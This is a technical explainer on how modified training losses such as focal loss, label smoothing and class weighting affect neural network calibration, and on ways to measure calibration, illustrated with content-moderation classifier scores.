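# How modified training losses change the calibration of neural network probabilities

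## What a predicted probability claims and how a training loss shapes it

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless messages. Neural network classifiers usually also report a probability for each class, and people act on these probabilities, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It depends in part on the loss, the formula that penalizes each mistake in training. Researchers often change the loss to make a network more accurate or to help it with rare classes, which also changes the probabilities.

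OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that detects harmful text and images. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) presents these scores as the probability that content violates the relevant policy.

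Suppose a message scores 0.8 for harassment. On OpenAI's interpretation, about eighty out of a hundred messages with that score would break the harassment policy. The score doesn't identify which ones. It also doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that certainly breaks the policy should score higher than a remark that may or may not be a death threat.

A predicted probability needs a stated event, because another service can use the same number for a different one. Perspective API is a comment-scoring service that will close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. According to its documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question, a toxicity score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. If a rule banned anything most readers find toxic, a hundred such comments might all break it, so the frequency of violations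 would be 100% even though each comment scored 0.8.

### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. Logits can be negative or larger than one, so the network passes them through a function called softmax, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

q_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

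Here z_k is the logit for class k, K is the number of classes and q_k is the predicted probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A language model does the same calculation over its whole vocabulary. Its input is the text so far, and each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is a class.

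With two classes, a single logit is enough, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The logit is then the logarithm of the odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of about 1.39. The moderation scores for the war film add up to more than 1, so they cannot come from one softmax across the thirteen categories, and each category is in effect a separate yes-or-no question.

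Softmax ensures that a network's outputs are positive and sum to one, but it does not ensure that, of a hundred messages given a 0.8 probability of being harmful, eighty turn out to be harmful.

### Calibration and discrimination

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration in terms of confidence, the highest predicted probability among the classes. For every value p, a share p of the predictions made with confidence p must be correct. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident when it is lower. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) presents both this definition and a stricter one, under which the predicted probability of each class must match how often that class occurs, even for classes the network did not pick. The interpretation of the harassment score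 above uses the stricter definition.

Terms such as "overconfident" can mislead when one class is rare. Suppose a network gives each message in a set a 0.02 probability of being harmful, and 10% of them are harmful. The network predicts "harmless" for each message with confidence 0.98, but it is right 90% of the time. It is therefore overconfident, even though its predicted probability of harm is too low.

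A calibrated network can also give the wrong probability for individual inputs. The true class probability, η, is the chance that an input with exactly these features belongs to the class. If half of the messages that score 0.8 have η = 0.6 and the other half have η = 1, the network is perfectly calibrated on that group, but 0.8 is wrong for every message in it.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones, regardless of their numerical values, and calibration does not measure it. Suppose four of ten messages are harmful, and a network gives each harmful message 0.30 and each harmless one 0.20. Its ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.25 would separate the two groups without error. But the scores are poorly calibrated, because every message at 0.30 is harmful and none at 0.20 is. A platform that flagged everything above 0.5 would miss all four harmful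 messages. A second network that gives all ten messages 0.40 is perfectly calibrated, since four in ten are harmful, but its scores don't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

Common performance figures measure only how the scores rank cases. One is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a related measure for each category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Squaring every score would leave these values unchanged, because squaring numbers between 0 and 1 keeps their order. The document gives no calibration figure, so it doesn't support reading a score of 0.8 as meaning that 80 in 100 such cases are positive. A platform with a fixed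 threshold still depends on the numerical values, and OpenAI warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

### Cross-entropy and proper losses

Training starts from examples that people have labelled. For each example, the network computes its predicted probabilities and the loss converts them into a penalty. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times.

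The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at q = 0.9, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 2.303 at q = 0.1. A confident mistake therefore produces about 22 times the loss of an equally confident correct answer. The loss reaches 4.6 at q = 0.01 and has no upper limit.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives the slope of cross-entropy with respect to a logit as the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a network predicts a probability of 0.8 that a message is harmful, the slope for the harm logit is −0.2 when the message is harmful, so training raises the logit, and 0.8 when it is harmless, so training lowers the logit. If a hundred messages share the same features and eighty are harmful, the slopes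 sum to 80 × (−0.2) + 20 × 0.8 = 0, and the logit stays where it is. At any other predicted probability, the slopes would not cancel and the logit would move.

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, use the same case, a combination of features that occurs 100 times with 80 positives, to explain what a proper loss is. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true class probability, and strictly proper if it is lowest only there. For cross-entropy with two classes the expected loss is

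−η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q),

and its slope with respect to q is zero only at q = η. The table works out the average loss over the hundred cases for several predictions. Beside cross-entropy stand the squared difference between prediction and outcome, which is also strictly proper, and the plain absolute difference, which is not proper.

| Predicted probability q | Cross-entropy | Squared difference | Absolute difference |
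|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.526 | 0.170 | 0.380 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.206 |

The first two losses are lowest at q = 0.8. The absolute difference keeps falling until q = 1, so a network trained on it would do best to call all hundred messages certainly harmful. This loss would teach the network to report the wrong probability, even though it looks like a reasonable measure of error.

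Properness determines where the minimum of the loss is, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions that a well-behaved objective does not guarantee that a trained network will reach it. Real messages seldom recur a hundred times with identical features. When each appears once, with one label, cross-entropy on that example keeps falling as q approaches 1.

### Why people change the loss

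Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, introduced focal loss to keep the many easy examples from dominating the training of object detectors. Their detector examined around 100,000 locations in each image, nearly all of them background. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on 100,000 background locations and 0.1 on 100 real objects, the background contributes a total cross-entropy of about 10,500 and the objects about 230. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability given to the correct class and the developer chooses γ. With γ = 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, the background's total falls to about 105 and the objects' total only to about 187.

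Label smoothing is a form of regularisation, a restraint on training that helps a network do well on new inputs. It takes a share α of the target probability from the labelled class and spreads it equally over all classes. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced it because targets of 1 and 0 keep driving the logits apart, which can lead a network to overfit, or learn its training examples too closely. With α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the labelled class gets a target of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, label smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

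Class weighting gives rare classes more influence by multiplying the loss on each example by a weight that depends on its class. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) gives the usual weight as one divided by the number of examples in the class. With 100 harmful messages and 9,900 harmless ones, each harmful message then counts 99 times as much as a harmless one. A milder version divides by the square root of the class size instead, which reduces the ratio to about 10. Class weighting is often combined with other changes to the loss. Lin and colleagues, for example, used it with focal loss in their main experiments because the combination was slightly more accurate.

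None of these changes was originally meant to produce calibrated probabilities. Label smoothing comes closest, since its inventors wanted to make the network less confident, but they judged the result by the error rate and did not compare confidence with observed frequencies. Vasilev and D'yakonov trace the use of both focal loss and label smoothing for calibration to later work.

### Adjusting the probabilities after training

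A developer can also leave the training unchanged and correct the network's probabilities afterwards, which is called post-hoc calibration. The developer fits a simple function to the network's outputs on labelled examples held out from training, then applies that function to every later prediction. The network's weights stay fixed.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. With two classes, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a prediction of 0.98 (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 0.875 (odds of 7 to 1). Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out examples. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

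Fitting T is easy unless the network gets every held-out example right, in which case the best T is zero and every prediction becomes a certainty. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is a single best T as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. With a small held-out set, the network can get every example right by luck, and they suggest forbidding values of T below 1 as a simple guard.

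Temperature scaling cannot correct every calibration error. Suppose only 10% of the messages given a probability of 0.5 are harmful. Their logit is 0, and 0 divided by any temperature is still 0, so the prediction stays at 0.5. Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for an older type of classifier called the support vector machine, can correct this error because it adds an intercept. It replaces the logit z with az + b before applying the sigmoid, and the developer again fits the slope a and intercept b on held-out data. An intercept of −2.2 moves 0.5 down to about 0.1. Temperature scaling for two classes is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0.

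Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the ranking of messages, so discrimination doesn't change. However, it can move a message's probability across 0.5 and so change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling is the only adjustment linear in the logits that never changes a prediction. Both methods assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as later inputs. A moderation team that fitted its intercept on last year's messages can't be sure that this holds for this year's.

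## How calibration is measured

A single message is either harmful or harmless, so nobody can check a predicted probability of 0.8 against that message alone. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions with similar values and compare the predictions in each group with how often the event happened in that group. How they group the predictions can change the result. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which changing the number of groups changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

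### Expected calibration error

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher divides the range of confidence into M intervals, or bins, and sorts the test predictions into them. In each bin the researcher finds the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence, then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

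Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into three bins.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.044, so confidence differs from accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average. The network is overconfident in the two upper bins and underconfident in the lowest one, but the ECE includes only the size of each gap, not its direction. Overall confidence (0.81) and overall accuracy (0.786) differ by only 0.024 because the underconfident predictions offset some of the overconfident ones.

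Unlike the single number, a reliability diagram shows each bin separately. It plots the bin's accuracy against its average confidence, so a perfectly calibrated network has all its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the points at 0.95 and 0.75 lie below the diagonal and the point at 0.55 lies above it. Vasilev and D'yakonov suggest also showing what fraction of the predictions each bin holds, since a large gap in a nearly empty bin matters little. Some researchers report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, regardless of how many predictions that bin holds.

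With two classes, researchers can instead plot the frequency of the positive class against its predicted probability. A point below the diagonal then means that the network overestimates the probability of the positive class. If the predicted probability is below 0.5, the network is therefore underconfident in its prediction of the negative class.

### Gaps that arise by chance and gaps that binning hides

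A perfectly calibrated network rarely has an ECE of zero on a test set. In a bin of 50 predictions, all at 0.8 and each correct with probability 0.8, the observed accuracy varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057, and the average absolute gap is about 0.045. If every bin had this average gap, the network's ECE would average about 0.045, slightly more than that of the miscalibrated network in the table. With 5,000 predictions in the bin, the average gap would shrink to about 0.0045.

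These chance gaps don't cancel across bins, because the ECE adds absolute values. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect by simulating predictions from models whose true calibration error they had set themselves. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least trustworthy when a researcher compares two networks that are both nearly calibrated. In another simulation they asked how many predictions it takes to detect miscalibration at all, allowing a 5% rate of false alarms. An error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points showed up reliably. (They measured the root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.)

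Binning can also make a network look better calibrated than it is. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.88, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.82. Both averages are 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE even though every prediction in it is off by 0.06. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They also found this effect in an ImageNet classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling, where 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02 but finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice as high.

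Choosing the number of bins is therefore a compromise. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each, which increases the gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance, while using fewer lets more real errors cancel within a bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the size of the test set, but it also depends on the true pattern of miscalibration, which the researcher doesn't know.

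### Improving the estimate

The usual choice is 15 bins of equal width. Many networks are so confident that most of their predictions land in the top bin, leaving the lower bins with a few predictions each. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tested.

A debiased estimator subtracts the gap that chance alone would produce. The version that Kumar and colleagues study works with squared gaps and replaces each one by

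(accuracy_m − confidence_m)² − accuracy_m × (1 − accuracy_m) / (n_m − 1).

In the calibrated bin of 50 predictions at 0.8, chance produces an average squared gap of 0.16 / 50 = 0.0032. The subtracted term also averages 0.0032, so the corrected estimate averages zero, though it can be negative in a particular sample. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the test set needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 then requires about 10 times as much test data instead of 100 times. The proof covers the squared calibration error. For ECE, they offer a similar correction that worked well in experiments but has no such guarantee.

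Roelofs and colleagues propose a different method, ECE-sweep, which adds equal-mass bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. They assume that a real network's accuracy rises with its confidence and that any dip is noise. They tested the method by using it to choose among three post-hoc calibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by ECE-sweep gave the same result as choosing by their best available estimate of the true error for seven classifiers, compared with three for the usual ECE. The debiased estimator did better than ECE-sweep when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

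Researchers often add a bootstrap interval to show how uncertain the estimate is. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and compute the calibration error again. Kumar and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times to obtain 90% intervals. The interval reflects the variation that comes from which examples happened to be in the test set, but it does not remove the upward bias of ECE. Resampling adds more chance variation, which increases the bias. For the calibrated bin of 50 examples, the average gap rises from about 0.045 in the original sample to about 0.064 in the resamples, so the whole interval can lie above the true value of zero.

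A bootstrap interval also describes only one trained network. Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so a second run with the same loss gives a different network with a different calibration error. Suppose a network trained with focal loss has an ECE of 0.030 and one trained with cross-entropy has 0.036, both with narrow intervals from a very large test set. If retraining with focal loss could as easily have given 0.038, the comparison is weak evidence about the losses. Researchers need several runs with each loss to measure this variation.

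### Top class, each class or the whole vector

ECE as defined above checks only the probability of the class that the network predicts. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that outputs a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. ECE would check only the 50%, but the patient also has good reason to care about the 10%.

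Classwise calibration error treats each class in turn as the positive one, computes a binned error for its predicted probability, and averages these errors over the classes. The average shrinks as the number of classes grows, because most of the probabilities are close to zero. The error for each class cannot exceed the frequency of the class plus its average predicted probability. Each of these two quantities sums to one over all K classes, so the classwise error is at most 2/K. With a thousand classes it cannot exceed 0.002, however badly calibrated the network is, so a value of 0.001 is not a sign of good calibration.

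The strictest requirement is that, among all inputs that receive the same probability vector, each class occurs with the probability given in the vector. A network can satisfy the classwise requirement and fail this one. Suppose it outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for three classes on some inputs and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) equally often on others. If the first class occurs in 60% of the former inputs and 40% of the latter, its probability of 0.5 is right on average but wrong for both vectors. Binning cannot easily detect such errors because the number of bins needed to cover all possible vectors grows very quickly with the number of classes.

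### The calibration intercept and slope

Medical researchers usually work with one event, such as a heart attack within ten years, and often summarise calibration with two numbers. They take the logit z of each predicted probability and fit a logistic regression to the observed outcomes:

ln(odds of the event) = a + bz

The formula is the same as in Platt scaling, but here the researcher uses a and b to describe the errors without changing the predictions. A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1.

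A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, events predicted at 0.98 happen 87.5% of the time and events predicted at 0.02 happen 12.5% of the time. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to 0.5. The intercept shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, and researchers usually estimate it with the slope fixed at 1. An intercept of −0.5 then means the actual odds are about 0.61 times the predicted odds, so events predicted at 0.8 happen about 71% of the time.

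The intercept and slope use all the data at once, so they need no bins and vary less from sample to sample than a binned error does. They also show what kind of error the model makes, which ECE does not. But they can only describe errors that are linear in the logits. A model that underestimates risks near 0.3 and overestimates them near 0.6 can still have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1, so a calibration plot is still useful.

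### Splitting a proper score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. It is a strictly proper loss, and because it needs no bins, researchers often report it as evidence of calibration. However, it measures discrimination as well. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, restate a classic decomposition that separates the two:

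Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty equals π(1 − π), where π is the base rate. Resolution measures how much the frequency of the event at each predicted value differs from the base rate. The calibration error here is the average squared gap between each predicted value and the frequency of the event at that value.

The two networks from the earlier discussion of discrimination show why the split matters. Each scored ten messages, four of which were harmful, so uncertainty is 0.24 for both.

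| Predictions | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 if harmful, 0.20 if harmless | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 for every message | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The badly calibrated network has the lower (better) Brier score, because its perfect ranking improves the score more than its inaccurate probabilities worsen it. A researcher who took the lower score as a sign of better calibration would pick the wrong network.

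Every proper loss splits in a similar way into a calibration error and a remainder. For the Brier score, the remainder is uncertainty minus resolution. For cross-entropy, the calibration error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The remainder is the loss that would be left if the network replaced each predicted value with the frequency observed at that value. It can be large because the outcomes are inherently unpredictable or because the network has missed a pattern in the inputs. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that one cannot tell which from the loss alone.

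### Calibration error as the loss that recalibration could remove

The split suggests a way to estimate calibration error without bins, as the difference between the network's loss and its loss after the best possible recalibration. In the table, recalibration would change 0.30 to 1 and 0.20 to 0, which would lower the Brier score from 0.22 to zero. Recalibration can't improve the network that always predicts 0.40.

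*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds an estimator on this idea. The estimator divides the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration function on four of them and measures how much the function lowers the loss on the fifth. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the results. An imperfect function lowers the loss less than the best one would, so the estimate is on average at or below the true calibration error, though it can exceed it by chance in a single sample.

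Earlier estimators of this kind could not measure the average absolute gap, because no single proper loss has that gap as its calibration error. Berta and colleagues made it measurable by letting the loss depend on the network's own prediction q. In the two-class case, the recalibration function only has to estimate whether the event happens more or less often than q. A held-out example then contributes y − q if the estimate is "more" and q − y if it is "less", where y is the outcome.

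The first table in this section can serve as an example, with "the answer is correct" as the event. Correct guesses of "less", "less" and "more" for the three groups give 0.025 + 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.044, the same as the ECE. A wrong guess for the middle group turns its 0.009 into −0.009 and lowers the estimate to 0.026. Wrong guesses have little effect where the network is nearly calibrated, and the right guess is easier to make where it is badly calibrated. The same method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which here are 0.034 and 0.010.

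To estimate calibration error, V-ECE first fits temperature scaling and then adds a set of decision trees to correct the remaining errors. Berta and colleagues tested it on predictions from 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers. They fitted a separate model to the real outcomes and drew new labels from its probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error of the new data exactly. On the multiclass data, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators. Its estimate exceeded the true error in 5–10% of the samples, compared with 99% for the existing multiclass method. With two classes, its advantage was small, and when calibration error was measured as the absolute gap, V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins.

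V-ECE tends to underestimate calibration error. Its median estimate was 84% of the true absolute error with two classes and 72% with more. For squared error, the figures were 37% and 30%, respectively. Estimators that used the same data for fitting and measurement were better at ranking two-class models by absolute calibration error. All the classifiers used tabular data, and Berta and colleagues caution that image or language models may be miscalibrated in different ways.

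### Smooth calibration error

A tiny change in the predictions can greatly change the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a network gives every message a 0.5 probability of being harmful, and half of them are, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions change to 0.501 for the harmful messages and 0.499 for the harmless ones, the actual rates of harm in the two groups are 1 and 0. Each prediction is then 0.499 away from the actual rate, so the exact ECE, computed without bins, rises from 0 to 0.499.

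Binned ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall. With 15 equal-width bins, both values land in the middle bin, their errors cancel, and the binned ECE is zero. With 10 bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates them, and the binned ECE is about 0.5. Błasiok and colleagues use a similar example to argue for measuring a network's miscalibration as the smallest average change in its predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. Here that change is 0.001, which moves every prediction back to 0.5.

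This distance is hard to compute directly, but smooth calibration error approximates it. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, define it as

smCE = max over w of the average of w(q) × (y − q),

where q is the predicted probability, y is the outcome and w is a weighting function with values between −1 and 1. The function has to vary slowly: if two predictions differ by 0.01, their weights can differ by at most 0.01. Without that restriction, the best weight would be +1 wherever events happen more often than predicted and −1 wherever they happen less often, and the formula would give the ECE. In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005. Its stability also makes it convenient for proofs, and *L_2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small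 Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) bounds it for certain training methods.

It is less clear how much the jumps matter for real networks. In the example, the frequency of harm goes from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical predictions. When the frequency changes continuously with the prediction, a bound in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) guarantees that a small smooth calibration error implies a small ECE. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed version that cannot jump and found that the two were close on pre-trained image classifiers. For researchers who keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting ECE. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration.

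A small smooth calibration error does not guarantee good decisions either. If the two predictions are swapped, so that harmful messages get 0.499 and harmless ones 0.501, the smooth calibration error is still about 0.0005, but a platform that removes every message above 0.5 gets every decision wrong. Gopalan and colleagues prove that such cases exist however small the error is. As a remedy, they analyse adding a little random noise to each prediction before acting on it, so that decisions no longer depend on tiny differences.

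### What a low calibration error can hide

A network that always predicts the base rate, like the one that gave every message 0.40, has an ECE of zero. A modified loss that pushed every prediction towards the base rate could therefore improve the ECE while making the network less useful. For this reason, studies of modified losses also need to report discrimination or a proper score.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can also hide poor calibration on rare hazards, because easy negative cases dominate the average. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A network gives 9,800 messages a probability of 0.002, and 20 of them are harmful, which is almost exactly the predicted rate. It gives the other 200 a probability of 0.8, but only 80 of them, or 40%, are harmful. Because those 200 messages are only 2% of the total, the ECE is about 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008.

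The Brier score doesn't solve this. It is 0.0100 for the network and 0.0099 for a constant prediction of 0.01, so the constant prediction scores slightly better even though it cannot identify any harmful messages. Correcting the 200 predictions from 0.8 to 0.4 would reduce the network's score to 0.0068. Prati and Johari show that the Brier score depends on the base rate, whereas squared errors averaged separately over positives and negatives do not, provided the scores within each class stay the same. The network's average squared error is 0.23 on harmful messages, against 0.98 for the constant prediction, and 0.008 on harmless messages, against 0.0001. Neither average measures calibration by itself, because a network that gave every message a probability of 1 of being harmful would have no error on the harmful ones.

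Averages can also hide miscalibration in small groups of people. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated for the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of many chosen groups, which takes enough data on every group.

### Which measure suits which question

Whether to measure calibration for the top class or for a particular class depends on how the probabilities will be used. A platform that accepts the network's answers above some confidence needs top-class calibration, while one that acts on the predicted probability of harm needs calibration for the harmful class, especially near the threshold for acting.

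| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Can users trust the confidence of the chosen answer? | Top-class ECE with equal-mass bins, or V-ECE, with a reliability diagram |
| Can users trust the probability of one particular class? | Calibration error for that class alone |
| Are all the class probabilities right together? | V-ECE on the whole probability vector |
| Are the predictions too high overall, or too extreme? | Calibration intercept and slope |
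| Which training loss gives better probabilities? | Brier score or cross-entropy, split into calibration error and remainder, over several training runs |
| Are warnings about a rare hazard reliable? | Frequency of the hazard among high-scoring cases, with the number of cases |
| Would small changes in the predictions restore calibration? | Smooth calibration error |

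## What each modified loss asks for when data are unlimited

Suppose a network had unlimited training data and could output any probability for any combination of features. For each combination, training would then find the prediction with the lowest average loss, called the ideal minimiser. This prediction equals the true class probability η under cross-entropy, but differs from η under focal loss, label smoothing and class weighting. A short calculation gives its exact value for each of these losses, and a developer who knows the loss can invert the calculation to recover η from the prediction.

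Two messages from a platform where 1% of messages are harmful can serve as test cases for every loss. One has a true probability of 0.8 of being harmful, and the other has 0.01. Real networks have limited data and don't reach the ideal minimiser, so the calculations show only the direction and size of the distortion caused by the loss itself.

### Focal loss

Focal loss scales cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, so for an input with true class probabilities η_1 to η_K its expected value is

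−Σ_k η_k (1 − q_k)^γ ln q_k.

The predicted probabilities must sum to one, so raising one of them lowers others. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one class to another leaves the expected loss unchanged, which means that its slope is the same for every class. The slope for class k is −η_k φ(q_k) / q_k, where

φ(q) = (1 − q)^γ − γ q (1 − q)^(γ−1) ln q.

Since η_k φ(q_k) / q_k has the same value for every class, η_k is proportional to q_k / φ(q_k):

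η_k = [q_k / φ(q_k)] / Σ_j [q_j / φ(q_j)]

Komisarenko and Kull prove that focal loss is convex in the predicted probabilities, so this point is a minimum.

Focal loss multiplies the slope of cross-entropy by φ. With γ = 0, φ is 1 everywhere, so focal loss becomes cross-entropy and q equals η. With γ = 2, φ is 0.11 at q = 0.8 and 1.16 at q = 0.2. Focal loss is therefore almost flat for a well-predicted example and slightly steeper than cross-entropy for a badly predicted one, even though its value is lower than that of cross-entropy for both.

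The effect is easy to see with the earlier hundred messages, eighty of them harmful. At a predicted probability of 0.8, where the slopes of cross-entropy cancel, the slope of focal loss with respect to the harm logit is −0.022 for each harmful message and 0.924 for each harmless one. The slopes sum to 80 × (−0.022) + 20 × 0.924, or about 16.7, so training lowers the logit. They cancel only when the prediction has fallen to 0.627. (Komisarenko and Kull give about 0.62 for this case.)

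For the message with η = 0.01, the prediction that minimises focal loss is 0.154, about fifteen times too high. In a set of 10,000 such messages, about 100 would be harmful, but the predictions would add up to more than 1,500. The distortion grows with γ. With γ = 1 the predictions for the two messages are 0.686 and 0.073, and with γ = 3 they are 0.594 and 0.220.

### What focal loss preserves and what it distorts

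In both cases the prediction moves towards 0.5 but stays on the same side of it, so the predicted class doesn't change. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the most likely class stays on top for any γ and any number of classes, because the ideal minimiser keeps the classes in the same order as their true probabilities. Focal loss therefore doesn't reduce accuracy in the ideal case.

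Focal loss is provably not strictly proper for any γ above zero. The probabilities that minimise its expected value equal the true class probabilities η only in special cases, such as when one class is certain or when several classes are equally likely and the rest are impossible. Outside these cases, a network that reaches the minimum is always underconfident when there are two classes. With more classes, it is underconfident whenever its confidence is above 0.5 and below 1.

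At lower confidence, focal loss can make a network overconfident because of the shape of φ, which starts at 1 for q = 0, rises to a peak, and falls to 0 at q = 1. With γ = 3, φ peaks near q = 0.085 and drops back below 1 near q = 0.25. Dividing each prediction by its φ and rescaling the results to sum to one recovers η. If the top prediction is below 0.085, it has the largest φ, so the division reduces it the most and its true probability is lower than predicted. If the top prediction is above 0.25, it has the smallest φ, so its true probability is higher than predicted. Between these values, whether the network is overconfident depends on its predictions for the other classes.

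Suppose a network with 93 classes and γ = 3 gives one class a probability of 0.08 and each of the other 92 classes 0.01. The values of φ are 1.292 and 1.106, so q/φ is 0.0619 for the top class and 0.00904 for each of the others. These 93 ratios sum to 0.894, so the true probability of the top class is 0.0619 / 0.894 = 0.069, and the network's confidence of 0.08 is too high.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues expect underconfidence to be more common in practice, and overconfidence to be a risk mainly when there are many classes and γ is small. They found overconfidence with as few as five classes, but only when γ was 0.03 or less and all the predictions were nearly equal.

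Focal loss can also change how a multiclass network ranks inputs. In the example above, the prediction for a class with η = 0.069 was 0.08. For an input with only two possible classes, where the same class had η = 0.01, the network's prediction for it would be 0.220. Ranking the inputs by that class's predicted probability would put the second input first, even though the class is less likely there. This can't happen in a two-class problem, because the prediction always rises with η.

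These theorems compare the ideal minimiser with η at each input. They don't establish whether a trained network will be underconfident on a test set, where focal loss can still improve calibration if limited data would otherwise have made the network overconfident.

### Undoing focal loss

The formula for η_k is itself the correction, since it takes the network's predictions and returns the true probabilities. Komisarenko and Kull call it the focal calibration map. With two classes, it multiplies the odds by a ratio of two values of φ:

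η / (1 − η) = [q / (1 − q)] × [φ(1 − q) / φ(q)]

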